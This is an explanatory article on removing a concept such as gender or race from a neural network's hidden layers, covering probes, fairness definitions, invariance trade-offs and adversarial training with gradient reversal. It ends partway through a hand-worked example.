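# Removing a concept from a neural network's hidden layers with adversarial and orthogonality losses

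## What it means to remove a concept from a hidden layer

Concept removal means training or editing a neural network so that its internal activations no longer carry a chosen property of the input, called the *concept*, such as a person's gender, race or diagnosis. Researchers also call it censoring, concept erasure or, where the property marks a social group, fair representation learning. Many methods add a term to the training loss, the error score that training minimizes. The term is large when the activations reveal the concept, so training has to balance keeping it small against accuracy on the *main task*, the job the network is built to do.

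A neural network is a chain of layers. Each one takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The layers between the input and the final output are hidden layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the vector of a hidden layer's activations is its *representation* of the input.

### A model that reads biographies

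Suppose a network reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained such models on 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, the most common being professor (118,400 people) and the least common rapper (1,406). Each biography's opening sentence names the occupation, so the researchers removed that sentence before training. A model might then have to predict "nurse" from text that mentions a degree and years of experience in patient support and weight-loss surgery.

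Their neural network turns each word into a vector, processes the words in both directions, and takes a weighted average of the results, h. A final layer then converts h into a probability for each occupation. The network can therefore be split into an *encoder*, which computes h from the text, and a classifier, which computes the prediction from h alone. Working on a hidden layer is appealing because, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, if h is not predictive of gender, then the prediction cannot depend on gender either.

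To test whether h predicts gender, researchers freeze the trained network, compute h for many biographies, and train a new classifier, called a *probe*, to predict gender from h alone. They then test the probe on people it has not seen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study how a network develops its solution to the main task, and reported that the task's classes become easier to separate with each deeper layer. Concept removal uses probes to check for a label the network was not meant to learn. *Leakage* is the probe's accuracy minus chance accuracy. If half the people are women and the probe is right 64.5% of the time, the leakage is 14.5 percentage points.

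### Why the network encodes gender at all

A biography can reveal gender even without names, pronouns or titles. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. A classifier based on word occurrences was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, against 50% for guessing. Words like "husband" and "women" revealed gender, but so did many weaker cues, far too many to delete. Modern text encoders capture more of this information. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) ran nine pretrained models over synthetic CVs and predicted gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies and 74.5%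 to 80.2% after scrubbing.

The input therefore contains information about gender, and training can lead an occupation model to keep it. If most nurses in the training data are women, for example, gender helps to predict "nurse". Elazar and Goldberg measured this effect in a network that classified the sentiment of tweets. They skewed the training data so that sentiment was correlated with the author's race, and a probe then recovered race from the representation 73.5% of the time.

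With perfectly balanced data, the probe still reached 64.5%, so the correlation was only part of the cause. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found the same in images. They trained a network to tell men's faces from women's and probed its last hidden layer for race, which was almost uncorrelated with gender in their data. The probe was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Its accuracy barely changed when every training face belonged to a single race.

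Song and Shmatikov explain that a network trained on gender and a network trained on race learn very similar features in their lower layers, and learn them early. Features general enough to solve one task also work for the other. They conjecture that varied training data lead networks to learn such general features. A gender classifier trained on 500 people's faces ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on 50, which gives the conjecture some support but does not establish it.

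### Reasons to take it out

Fairness is the most familiar motive for removing a concept. Leaving gender out of the inputs does not stop it from affecting decisions, because other features predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings. But a successful probe does not prove that the decisions are unfair. The probe is separate from the original model, so it can find information that the model never uses, as Belinkov (2021) emphasizes in *Probing Classifiers*. Even a model that uses gender may not produce a disparity. The occupation network of De-Arteaga and colleagues gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations where it treated men and women about equally well.

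A second motive, unrelated to social groups, is to stop a network from relying on a shortcut that fails on new data. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that recognises an animal by the landscape behind it and fails when the animal is photographed elsewhere. They also built a toy dataset of handwritten digits on striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicates the digit. A network can score well by using the angle and then fail on plain digits. Gender could be a similar shortcut in the biography model. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that the classifier may use it to separate otherwise similar occupations, such as physician and surgeon, which will fail where the mix of men and women is different.

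For privacy, leakage is itself the harm, whether or not the model uses the information. Some systems run the encoder on a phone and send only the representation to a server, assuming this protects the user. Hospitals have begun to share representations of medical images instead of the images themselves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies representations of chest X-rays that a hospital shares so that others can detect a collapsed lung. These vectors also show whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals invasive treatment. A participating site could train a probe on its own patients' records and apply it to the vectors shared by other sites.

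### Measuring unfair decisions

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, lists eight formal definitions of fairness. Two of them come up often in work on concept removal, and a table of counts shows how they differ.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 146 | 854 |
| Surgeons whom the model labels "surgeon" | 80 | 606 |
| People in other occupations | 9,854 | 9,146 |
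| People in other occupations whom the model labels "surgeon" | 99 | 91 |

The counts in the surgeon rows come from applying real rates to 1,000 surgeons and rounding. In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, 14.6% of surgeons were women, and their simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The counts in the other two rows are invented. They bring each gender's total to 10,000 people and assume that the model mislabels 1% of non-surgeons as surgeons.

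*Demographic parity* requires the model to give a label at the same rate in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. Here the model labels 1.8% of women (179 of 10,000) and 7.0% of men (697 of 10,000) as surgeons, so it does not satisfy demographic parity.

*Equalized odds* compares the two groups among people with the same true answer: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 (surgeons) and for y = 0 (everyone else). The model meets this condition for non-surgeons, since it labels 1% of them as surgeons in both groups, but it fails for surgeons, since it recognizes 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. The difference between those two rates, −16.5 points for women, is the *true-positive-rate gap*. Equal opportunity, a weaker condition from Hardt and colleagues, requires only that this gap be zero. Because of the gap,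 women make up only about 11.6% of the surgeons the model correctly identifies, so a recruiter who relies on it sees a more male profession than the real one.

A model that makes no errors would label exactly the 146 women and the 854 men, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, since a model that is right about everyone hardly seems discriminatory. Their argument is strong when the labels record facts, as occupation labels mostly do, but weaker when they record past human judgements. For example, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys deliberately train on gender-biased hiring scores because recruiters rarely have unbiased ones. A model that matched those scores perfectly would reproduce the bias.

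### Directions, correlation and independence

Many removal methods treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed how to find such a direction. They computed a layer's activations for examples with and without the concept, then fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the separating plane is the *concept activation vector*. For the biographies, the classifier would separate the activations for women's biographies from those for men's, and moving h along the vector would make it more like the representation of a woman's biography. Kim and colleagues then measured how fast the network's output changes as h moves that way. This tests whether the model responds to the concept, which a probe cannot do.

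Once there is a direction, removing it takes one line. Scale the vector to length one, call it u, and replace h with

h − (u·h)u.

The inner product u·h measures how far h extends along the unit vector u. Subtracting (u·h)u from h leaves a vector whose inner product with u is zero, because u·h − (u·h)(u·u) = 0 when u·u = 1.

What this achieves is orthogonality to u. People often confuse that with two other properties:

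- A representation is *orthogonal to a direction* u when u·h = 0 for every input, whatever the labels are.
- It is *uncorrelated with a label* when no coordinate of h tends to rise or fall with the label, which for a concept with two groups means that both groups have the same average h.
- It is *independent of a label* when h has the same distribution in every group, so that no probe of any kind can beat chance.

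Independence implies zero correlation, but zero correlation does not imply independence. He and colleagues note that nonlinear probes may still recover a concept from activations whose group averages match exactly. Orthogonality to u does not by itself guarantee independence or zero correlation, since the groups may also differ along other directions.

### Before, during or after training

Scrubbing changes the data before training starts. It takes little work, and in the biographies it narrowed the true-positive-rate gaps while accuracy stayed roughly the same, though some occupations kept very large gaps. It also depends on the medium. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that speech fuses the speaker's identity and accent with the words in one continuous signal, so nothing corresponds to deleting a pronoun.

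Other methods act during training by changing the loss. Han and colleagues sort these into penalties on differences in the model's outputs between groups, penalties on statistical dependence, and adversarial methods, which train a second classifier (the *adversary*) to predict the concept while the encoder learns to make it fail. These methods need concept labels for the training examples, but not when the finished model makes predictions.

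After training, one can correct the model's outputs or edit its activations. Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and set different decision thresholds for different groups, which requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Post-hoc projection instead applies a linear map to the activations. This suits the hospitals He and colleagues consider, which use a large pretrained network and do not want to retrain it.

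These options can be combined. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys asked whether adversarial training could replace scrubbing in recruitment, a use of AI that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and subjects to bias-mitigation duties. Adversarial training improved fairness mainly on unscrubbed biographies, and they recommend it as a complement to scrubbing.

### Where the idea came from

Adversarial removal grew out of work on domain adaptation, in which a network has labelled examples from one source, such as synthetic images, and must work on unlabelled examples from another, such as photographs. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) attached a second classifier to the encoder and trained it to tell the two sources apart. They trained the encoder to increase that classifier's error, using a layer that reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient.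 The resulting features were useful for the task and similar across both sources. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) presented the method for arbitrary architectures.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, credit domain adaptation as their inspiration and trace the adversarial principle to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. They replaced the domain with a sensitive variable. They predicted income while hiding gender, predicted hospital readmission while hiding race, and used the same method to erase surnames printed on photographs of faces. They also saw a practical advantage in making the representation fair, and not just the decision, because one party can take responsibility for its fairness while another builds any predictor on top of it.

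Elazar and Goldberg applied adversarial training to tweets in 2018 and found that a newly trained probe could still recover race, gender and age after the adversary's accuracy had dropped to chance. Song and Shmatikov were the first to study censoring inner layers, where earlier work had censored only the highest. They placed the adversary at each of five layers in turn and found that an attacker could get around censoring at one layer by using another. In 2023, Klochkov and colleagues addressed a related difficulty by penalising several layers at once, using concept activation vectors instead of an adversary. Which layer to choose is still an open question. *FairITR* (2026), a method for learning which treatment to give to whom, attaches its adversary to a hidden layer instead of the smaller output representation. The reasoning is that a richer space leaves more room to remove the sensitive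 attribute without losing information the treatment decision needs.

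## Deciding which kind of independence to require

"Independent of gender" can mean two different things for a representation, and the choice between them settles which loss to write and what it will cost. *Marginal invariance* means that h has the same distribution in every group:

P(h | A = 0) = P(h | A = 1).

*Class-conditional invariance* asks for this only among people who share a main-task label:

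P(h | A = 0, Y = y) = P(h | A = 1, Y = y), for every y.

In the biography model, marginal invariance compares all women with all men. Class-conditional invariance compares female surgeons with male surgeons and female nurses with male nurses, so the overall distributions may still differ if women and men hold different jobs.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, connect each condition to one of the fairness criteria defined earlier. Suppose a classifier computes its prediction from h alone, and let S be the set of vectors that it labels 1. Marginal invariance then implies demographic parity:

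P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(h ∈ S | A = 0)
= P(h ∈ S | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, by the same steps within each label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(h ∈ S | A = 0, Y = y)
= P(h ∈ S | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y).

In both proofs, the middle equality follows from the invariance assumption. The argument holds for any S, so the guarantee applies to every classifier later built on h. The reverse implications do not hold, because a model can assign each label to equal shares of both groups while a probe still recovers the group from h.

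### A disease that is more common in men

Suppose a disease affects 30% of men and 10% of women, and the data contain equally many of each. Imagine an ideal representation for diagnosis, in which h is 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy people and holds nothing else. It satisfies class-conditional invariance, because all sick people share one value of h and all healthy people share the other. It does not satisfy marginal invariance. A probe that guesses "man" for the sick and "woman" for the healthy is right about 30% of the men and 90% of the women:

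½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.60.

The diagnosis alone therefore produces ten points of leakage, and no method can remove them without damaging the diagnosis.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out the least possible damage. Under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 0.20. To see why, let q be the share of people whom the classifier labels sick, which parity makes equal for men and women. Only errors can make the share labelled sick differ from the share who are sick. The error rate is therefore at least |0.30 − q| among men and at least |q − 0.10| among women, and

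|0.30 − q| + |q − 0.10| ≥ 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

A classifier can reach this minimum. If it finds every sick woman but only a third of the sick men, it labels 10% of each group sick, with a 20% error rate for men and none for women. It could also find everyone who is sick and wrongly label another 20% of women as sick. The errors can be split differently between the groups, but at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in one group, because a small group's errors barely affect the average.

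The bound is looser when invariance is only approximate. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) show that the errors add up to at least the prevalence difference minus the total variation distance between the groups' representations. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For the ideal representation it is 0.20, which lowers the bound to zero.

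Class-conditional invariance carries no such penalty, since the ideal representation already satisfies it. It also limits the parity gap. Let t be the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, both now equal across groups. A group with prevalence π receives positive labels at the rate πt + (1 − π)f, so men and women differ by

(0.30 − 0.10)(t − f),

which never exceeds 0.20. Zhao and colleagues prove this limit in general. The formula also shows why no useful classifier can satisfy both criteria here. The gap vanishes only if t = f, and then the classifier labels sick and healthy people positive at the same rate.

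Class-conditional invariance also has drawbacks. With t = 0.80 and f = 0.05, the model labels 27.5% of men and 12.5% of women sick. Of the people it labels sick, 87% of the men but only 64% of the women are sick, so a doctor would have to interpret the same positive result differently for each sex. Parikh and colleagues show that, outside special cases such as a perfect classifier, class-conditional invariance conflicts with *calibration by group*, which means that a given risk score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. Marginal invariance also conflicts with it.

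If doctors diagnose men later, sick men will on average be more severely ill than sick women. Matching the two groups' distributions of h then hides a real medical difference, and the same h stands for a different severity in each sex.

Class-conditional invariance still holds when prevalence changes, as long as the disease looks the same in each group. If the disease becomes rarer among men, the representations of sick men still match those of sick women. Marginal invariance breaks because each group's overall distribution is a mixture of sick and healthy people, and the proportions have changed. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal prevalence across groups and tested them on data with growing differences in prevalence. The marginally invariant model's parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the class-conditional model's equalized-odds gap stayed small (0.05 at the start,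 0.03 at the end).

### What invariance cost on seven tasks

The same researchers measured these drawbacks on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In the main experiment, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them, which widened the difference in prevalence. After this deletion, 20% of the women and 62% of the men in the Dutch census training set had a high-level occupation.

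The researchers compared ordinary training with Fair Normalizing Flows, a method that models how each group's data are distributed and learns transformations that bring the groups' representations together. One version matches the groups overall, and another matches them within each label. The strength setting γ ranges from 0 to 1, and the main results use 1 for the tabular data and 0.95 for the X-rays. The researchers did 1,800 runs on tabular data and 60 on X-rays. To check for leakage, they trained linear and nonlinear probes on the finished representations and recorded the best score.

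The table reports AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Each cell lists the scores for ordinary training / marginal invariance / class-conditional invariance, averaged over three runs.

| Task (groups) | Main-task AUROC | AUROC of best group probe | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
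| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| High-level occupation, Dutch census (sex) | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| High violent-crime rate in a community (Black population share) | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Credit default, Taiwan (sex) | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
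| Reoffending within two years, COMPAS (race) | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema on chest X-ray (sex) | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart on chest X-ray (sex) | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The trade-off is clearest on the Dutch dataset. Marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Class-conditional invariance kept AUROC at 0.89 and the equalized-odds gap at 0.03, but left most of the parity gap. On the other tabular datasets, marginal invariance lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.18, and it widened the equalized-odds gap on all except COMPAS.

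The evidence for class-conditional invariance is less consistent than it appears in the main table. On the crime data, which have only 400 test rows, the method widened the equalized-odds gap, which it is meant to reduce. The paper's appendix also lists results for individual runs, and for this method they don't match the averages in the main table. On the income data, the individual runs have equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, but the average in the main table is 0.08. On the Dutch data, the discrepancy is small (0.06 or 0.07 in the runs, 0.03 in the table), so the contrast with marginal invariance holds there with either set of figures.

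On the X-rays, marginal invariance lowered AUROC by only about 0.01 and halved the equalized-odds gap. The small difference in edema prevalence between the sexes may explain why AUROC fell so little. A probe given only the true label could rank people by sex with an AUROC of (1 + prevalence difference)/2. This is 0.71 for the Dutch data and 0.55 for edema, which 31% of the men and 21% of the women in the test set had. Marginal training lowered the Dutch probe's AUROC to 0.52, far lower than is possible with accurate predictions of occupation. The edema probe's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.62 but stayed above 0.55, so the method could remove much of the information about sex without removing information about the diagnosis.

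The strength setting partly explains the narrower equalized-odds gap. For edema, marginal invariance reduced that gap from 0.10 to 0.02 at γ = 0.5, but the gap widened again to 0.05 at γ = 0.95. The results for enlarged heart are similar. Ordinary training left a parity gap of 0.15 for edema, more than the difference in prevalence, while class-conditional training nearly equalized the error rates and left a parity gap of 0.05. It looks as if ordinary training exaggerated the difference between the sexes, moderate removal corrected this, and strong removal overcorrected.

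Parikh and colleagues suspect that in many published successes, concept removal helped because it removed only part of the concept. They first tried adversarial training on the X-rays, in both marginal and class-conditional forms. Probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, even though the marginal form had reduced the equalized-odds gap for edema to 0.03. A smaller fairness gap is therefore poor evidence that the concept is gone.

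If only the decisions matter, it may be better to constrain the model's final scores than its representation. On the Dutch data, the researchers equalized the distribution of these scores across the sexes. This gave nearly the same parity gap as marginal invariance of h, with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, but the equalized-odds gap still rose to 0.26. They also tried a weaker class-conditional penalty that equalizes only the groups' average scores within each label. The averages matched almost exactly, but the equalized-odds gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 because the distributions still had different shapes.

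### Conditioning the penalty on the label

A marginal penalty can be made class-conditional by measuring dependence separately among examples with the same label. A simple way to do this with adversaries is to train one per label. Zhao and colleagues train one adversary on only the positive examples and another on only the negative ones, and train the encoder to defeat both. They score each adversary by its balanced error, which gives equal weight to the error rates on the two groups, so always predicting the larger group does no better than random guessing.

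Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, reach the same requirement from a different problem, in which a feature accompanies the label in the training data but not in use. Their example is a set of photographs in which most of the dogs happen to have light fur and most of the cats dark fur. They prove that a marginal penalty works against the right answer in such cases. In the linear version of the proof, a signal s determines the label, Y = ζs, and the way people collected the data ties the concept to the signal, A = αs + noise. A perfect classifier outputs Y, and its covariance with the concept is

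Cov(Y, A) = ζα Var(s).

This is zero only when α is zero, so a marginal penalty pushes the network away from the perfect classifier. A class-conditional penalty is zero for the perfect classifier, because its output is constant among examples with the same label and so cannot correlate with anything.

The researchers built three losses on this idea. One is the conditional mutual information between h and A:

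I(h; A | Y) = Σ p(h, a, y) log [ p(h, a | y) / (p(h | y) p(a | y)) ].

The fraction equals 1, and its logarithm 0, when h and A are independent given the label. The method estimates these densities again on each small batch of training examples. A second loss uses a kernel-based measure of conditional dependence called HSIC. For the third, two small networks transform h and A to maximize their partial correlation, and the main network then learns to reduce it. Partial correlation is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each variable the part that the label predicts.

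They tested the losses on tiny images of crosses and squares. Every training cross was green and every training square violet, while in the test images shape and colour were unrelated. In recognizing shape, the plain network reached 81.9% accuracy, four earlier debiasing methods reached 73.6% to 77.1%, and the three conditional losses reached 84.0% to 85.4%. Removing the conditioning from the mutual-information loss cut accuracy from 84.0% to 58.3%. The advantage over marginal penalties fits the theory. The small gain over the plain network is harder to explain, because when every cross is green, there is little colour variation within the class to penalize.

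The researchers varied how strongly fur colour correlated with species in real photographs of cats and dogs. The conditional HSIC loss beat its unconditional version in every biased setting where the two could be told apart. It did better than no penalty in seven of eight such settings, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points. Conditioning also makes the estimates noisier, because each comparison uses fewer examples.

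Reimers and colleagues say their argument applies to a system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning from road images when engineers have photographed flooded roads only at a special test site. The background then predicts the risk in the training images but will not do so on ordinary roads. They say the argument does not apply to a model that predicts absence from work and should ignore pregnancy, because sex does affect that outcome.

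### Whether the label causes the input

Parikh and colleagues see no reason ever to prefer marginal invariance. Work on spurious correlations suggests that this is too strong. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the requirement that changing an irrelevant attribute of the input, with everything else fixed, should leave the prediction unchanged. Nobody observes such pairs of inputs in ordinary data, so the researchers asked which independence condition a model with this property would have to satisfy. The answer depends on how the data arose:

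- If the label causes the input, the model must satisfy the class-conditional condition. A reviewer's opinion of a film, for example, shapes the text of the review.
- If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute, the model must satisfy the marginal condition. Readers vote a review helpful because of its text, for example, and books may attract both cheerful reviewers and generous voters.
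- If the input causes the label but the link comes from how people selected the data, the condition is class-conditional again, provided the link is purely spurious.

In experiments with the language model BERT, the matching penalty worked better. On a task where the label causes the text, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, which should not have affected the prediction. A marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than no penalty. On a task where the text causes the label, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy once the correlation in the test data had changed, and an unpenalized model could do worse than chance.

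By this rule, diagnosis calls for class-conditional invariance, since the disease changes the X-ray. So does the biography model, since people's work shapes what their biographies contain. Marginal invariance may be the right choice for a model that predicts recruiters' scores from CVs, because the recruiters read the CV before giving the score.

Neither condition guarantees the behaviour that Veitch and colleagues want. They acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a model comes to ignoring the attribute.

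Class-conditional invariance also relies on the diagnosis labels being correct. If doctors have recorded half of the sick women as healthy, it will match a "healthy" group of women that includes many sick ones to a group of men who really are healthy. It will also allow the hidden layers to reflect the recorded difference in prevalence as if that difference were real. Marginal invariance does not depend on the diagnosis labels, though the accuracy term in the loss still does.

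### When removal can improve accuracy

Many people remove a concept in the hope of a model that works better for every group, and not just more equally. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that this hope is futile when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They divide the input into features that the disease causes, such as a skin lesion, and features that group membership causes, such as skin pigmentation. A dataset is unbiased, in their terms, if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease features are known. The proof then takes three steps:

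1. Ordinary training keeps the group features only if they help to predict the training labels. Removal therefore has something to remove only if the training data are biased.
2. Removal discards the group features. This does no harm only if they would not have helped to predict the test labels, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased. If training and test data share a distribution, removal either has nothing to do or discards something useful.

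The first step is doubtful because ordinary training can keep information that the task does not need, as Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier showed. Jones and colleagues concede that if their assumption fails, removal might act as a regularizer, a constraint that helps a network learn from limited data, but they doubt that this matters for large networks with plenty of data. The second step does not rely on the assumption. Removal can never raise the best accuracy that the data allow, though it might help a particular network that falls short of that accuracy.

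To test the argument, they trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, using ordinary training and two adversarial methods, one marginal and one class-conditional. When the training and test data matched, marginal removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every dataset.

They then introduced bias into one group's training data and tested on the original data, which they treated as unbiased. They altered half of that group's positive cases in one of three ways: blurring the images (a difference in *presentation*), deleting the cases (*prevalence*) or relabelling them as healthy (*annotation*). Removal helped the affected group only when the bias came from blurring and a classifier could easily identify the group from an image. It did little for the other two kinds of bias. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, removal substantially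 reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the same features then indicate both the group and the disease.

The class-conditional method showed the same trends, so conditioning on the label does not solve the problems with removal in these cases. The experiments are limited because blurring is a cruder difference than most that occur in hospitals, and because the researchers used one adversarial weight per method for all the datasets, which may have been too high for some.

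### Reasons to remove the concept anyway

Ordinary networks may still encode more information about a concept than they need. A probe recovered sex from the X-ray models of Parikh and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.98, whereas the diagnosis alone would account for about 0.55. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical-image representations, found signs of sex and race even among patients with matching diagnoses, although its detection methods agreed only moderately. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading model encoded far more demographic information than radiologists could infer, and that it missed disease more often in women, Black patients and younger patients. Parikh and colleagues recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level needed for accurate and fair predictions.

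Evidence also suggests that networks use the excess. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on one hospital's chest X-rays. They compared how well a probe could predict each patient's age, race or sex with how much the models' error rates differed between groups. The two rose together, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. A correlation across models does not prove that the encoding causes the unequal errors, but adversarial removal and a method that focuses training on the worst-served group both closed gaps in missed diagnoses, with little loss of AUROC. Calibration gaps grew as the error gaps shrank, as expected from the theory.

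The models that were fairest where they were trained were often not the fairest at other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer at the training site tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at other hospitals. This fits the argument of Jones and colleagues, since a new hospital is the kind of distribution shift under which removal can help. The result also favours partial removal, tuned by its effect on error rates and calibration, over requiring strict invariance.

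Class-conditional invariance is not enough when privacy requires that the receiver of a representation learn nothing about a patient's sex. In the disease example, it still lets the receiver predict sex with 60% accuracy. Someone who needs this protection has to require marginal invariance and accept the errors that come with it.

Even marginal invariance protects only against people who do not know the main-task label. The classifier described earlier found every sick woman and a third of the sick men. Its output alone reveals nothing about sex, but anyone who learns that a patient is sick and that the classifier missed the disease knows the patient is a man. The effect was milder in the Dutch census models. Marginal invariance reduced the probe's overall AUROC from 0.77 to 0.52, but its AUROC among people with the same label rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

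## Writing an adversarial loss

An adversarial loss requires two classifiers that take h as input. The task classifier predicts the main-task label, and the adversary predicts the concept. Their losses, L_task and L_adv, are usually cross-entropies, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right answer, averaged over examples.

Training has two objectives:

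- The adversary minimizes L_adv.
- The encoder and the task classifier minimize L_task − λL_adv.

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly. The adversarial weight λ sets how much this counts against the main task, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Ganin and Lempitsky look for a saddle point, where neither side can lower its own loss by changing only its own weights. With learning rate μ, and with θ, ψ and φ for the weights of the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary, the updates are:

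- θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)
- ψ ← ψ − μ ∂L_task/∂ψ
- φ ← φ − μ ∂L_adv/∂φ

These updates differ from ordinary gradient descent only in the factor −λ. Minimizing L_task − λL_adv over all three sets of weights together would be a mistake, because the adversary would learn to give wrong answers. It can do this on any representation, so the encoder could stay unchanged.

### Alternating updates and gradient reversal

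One way to run this training is to freeze each side while the other learns:

```
x, y, a = next_batch()        # inputs, task labels, concept labels

# Update the adversary, with the encoder frozen
h = encoder(x)
loss_adv = cross_entropy(adversary(h), a)
step(adversary, loss_adv)

# Update the encoder and task classifier, with the adversary frozen
h = encoder(x)
loss_task = cross_entropy(task_classifier(h), y)
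loss_adv = cross_entropy(adversary(h), a)
step(encoder + task_classifier, loss_task - lam * loss_adv)
```

The layers trained in each step can vary. *Deep learning mitigates batch effects in Raman spectroscopy* describes an encoder that only scales each point of a light spectrum up or down. One step freezes the encoder and trains the rest of the network to predict both the main-task label (the status of a gene called IDH1) and the concept (which sample the spectrum came from). The other step trains only the encoder, with the sign of the concept loss reversed.

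Ganin and Lempitsky's alternative updates everything in a single pass. They insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary:

```
h = encoder(x)
loss_task = cross_entropy(task_classifier(h), y)
loss_adv = cross_entropy(adversary(reverse(h, lam)), a)
step(encoder + task_classifier + adversary, loss_task + loss_adv)
```

The layer returns h unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. No mathematical function does both, since a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1, so Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function". Backpropagation still works because it only requires a rule for each pass.

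The loss now has a plus sign in front of L_adv, because the layer supplies the minus. With a second minus in the loss, training would push the adversary to increase its own loss and the encoder to reduce it. The weight λ should also appear only once, because using it both in the layer and as a multiplier on L_adv would give the encoder a factor of λ², so an intended weight of 0.1 would become 0.01.

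Both procedures give the encoder the same gradient for the same weights. Gradient reversal is simpler and faster, but alternation allows several adversary updates before each encoder update, which can help with the instability of adversarial training (covered in a later section).

### One step by hand

Suppose the encoder turns a biography into the activations (1, 1). The concept label is 1, and the adversary is linear, with weights (0, 2) and no constant term. Its score is 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2, which gives the probability

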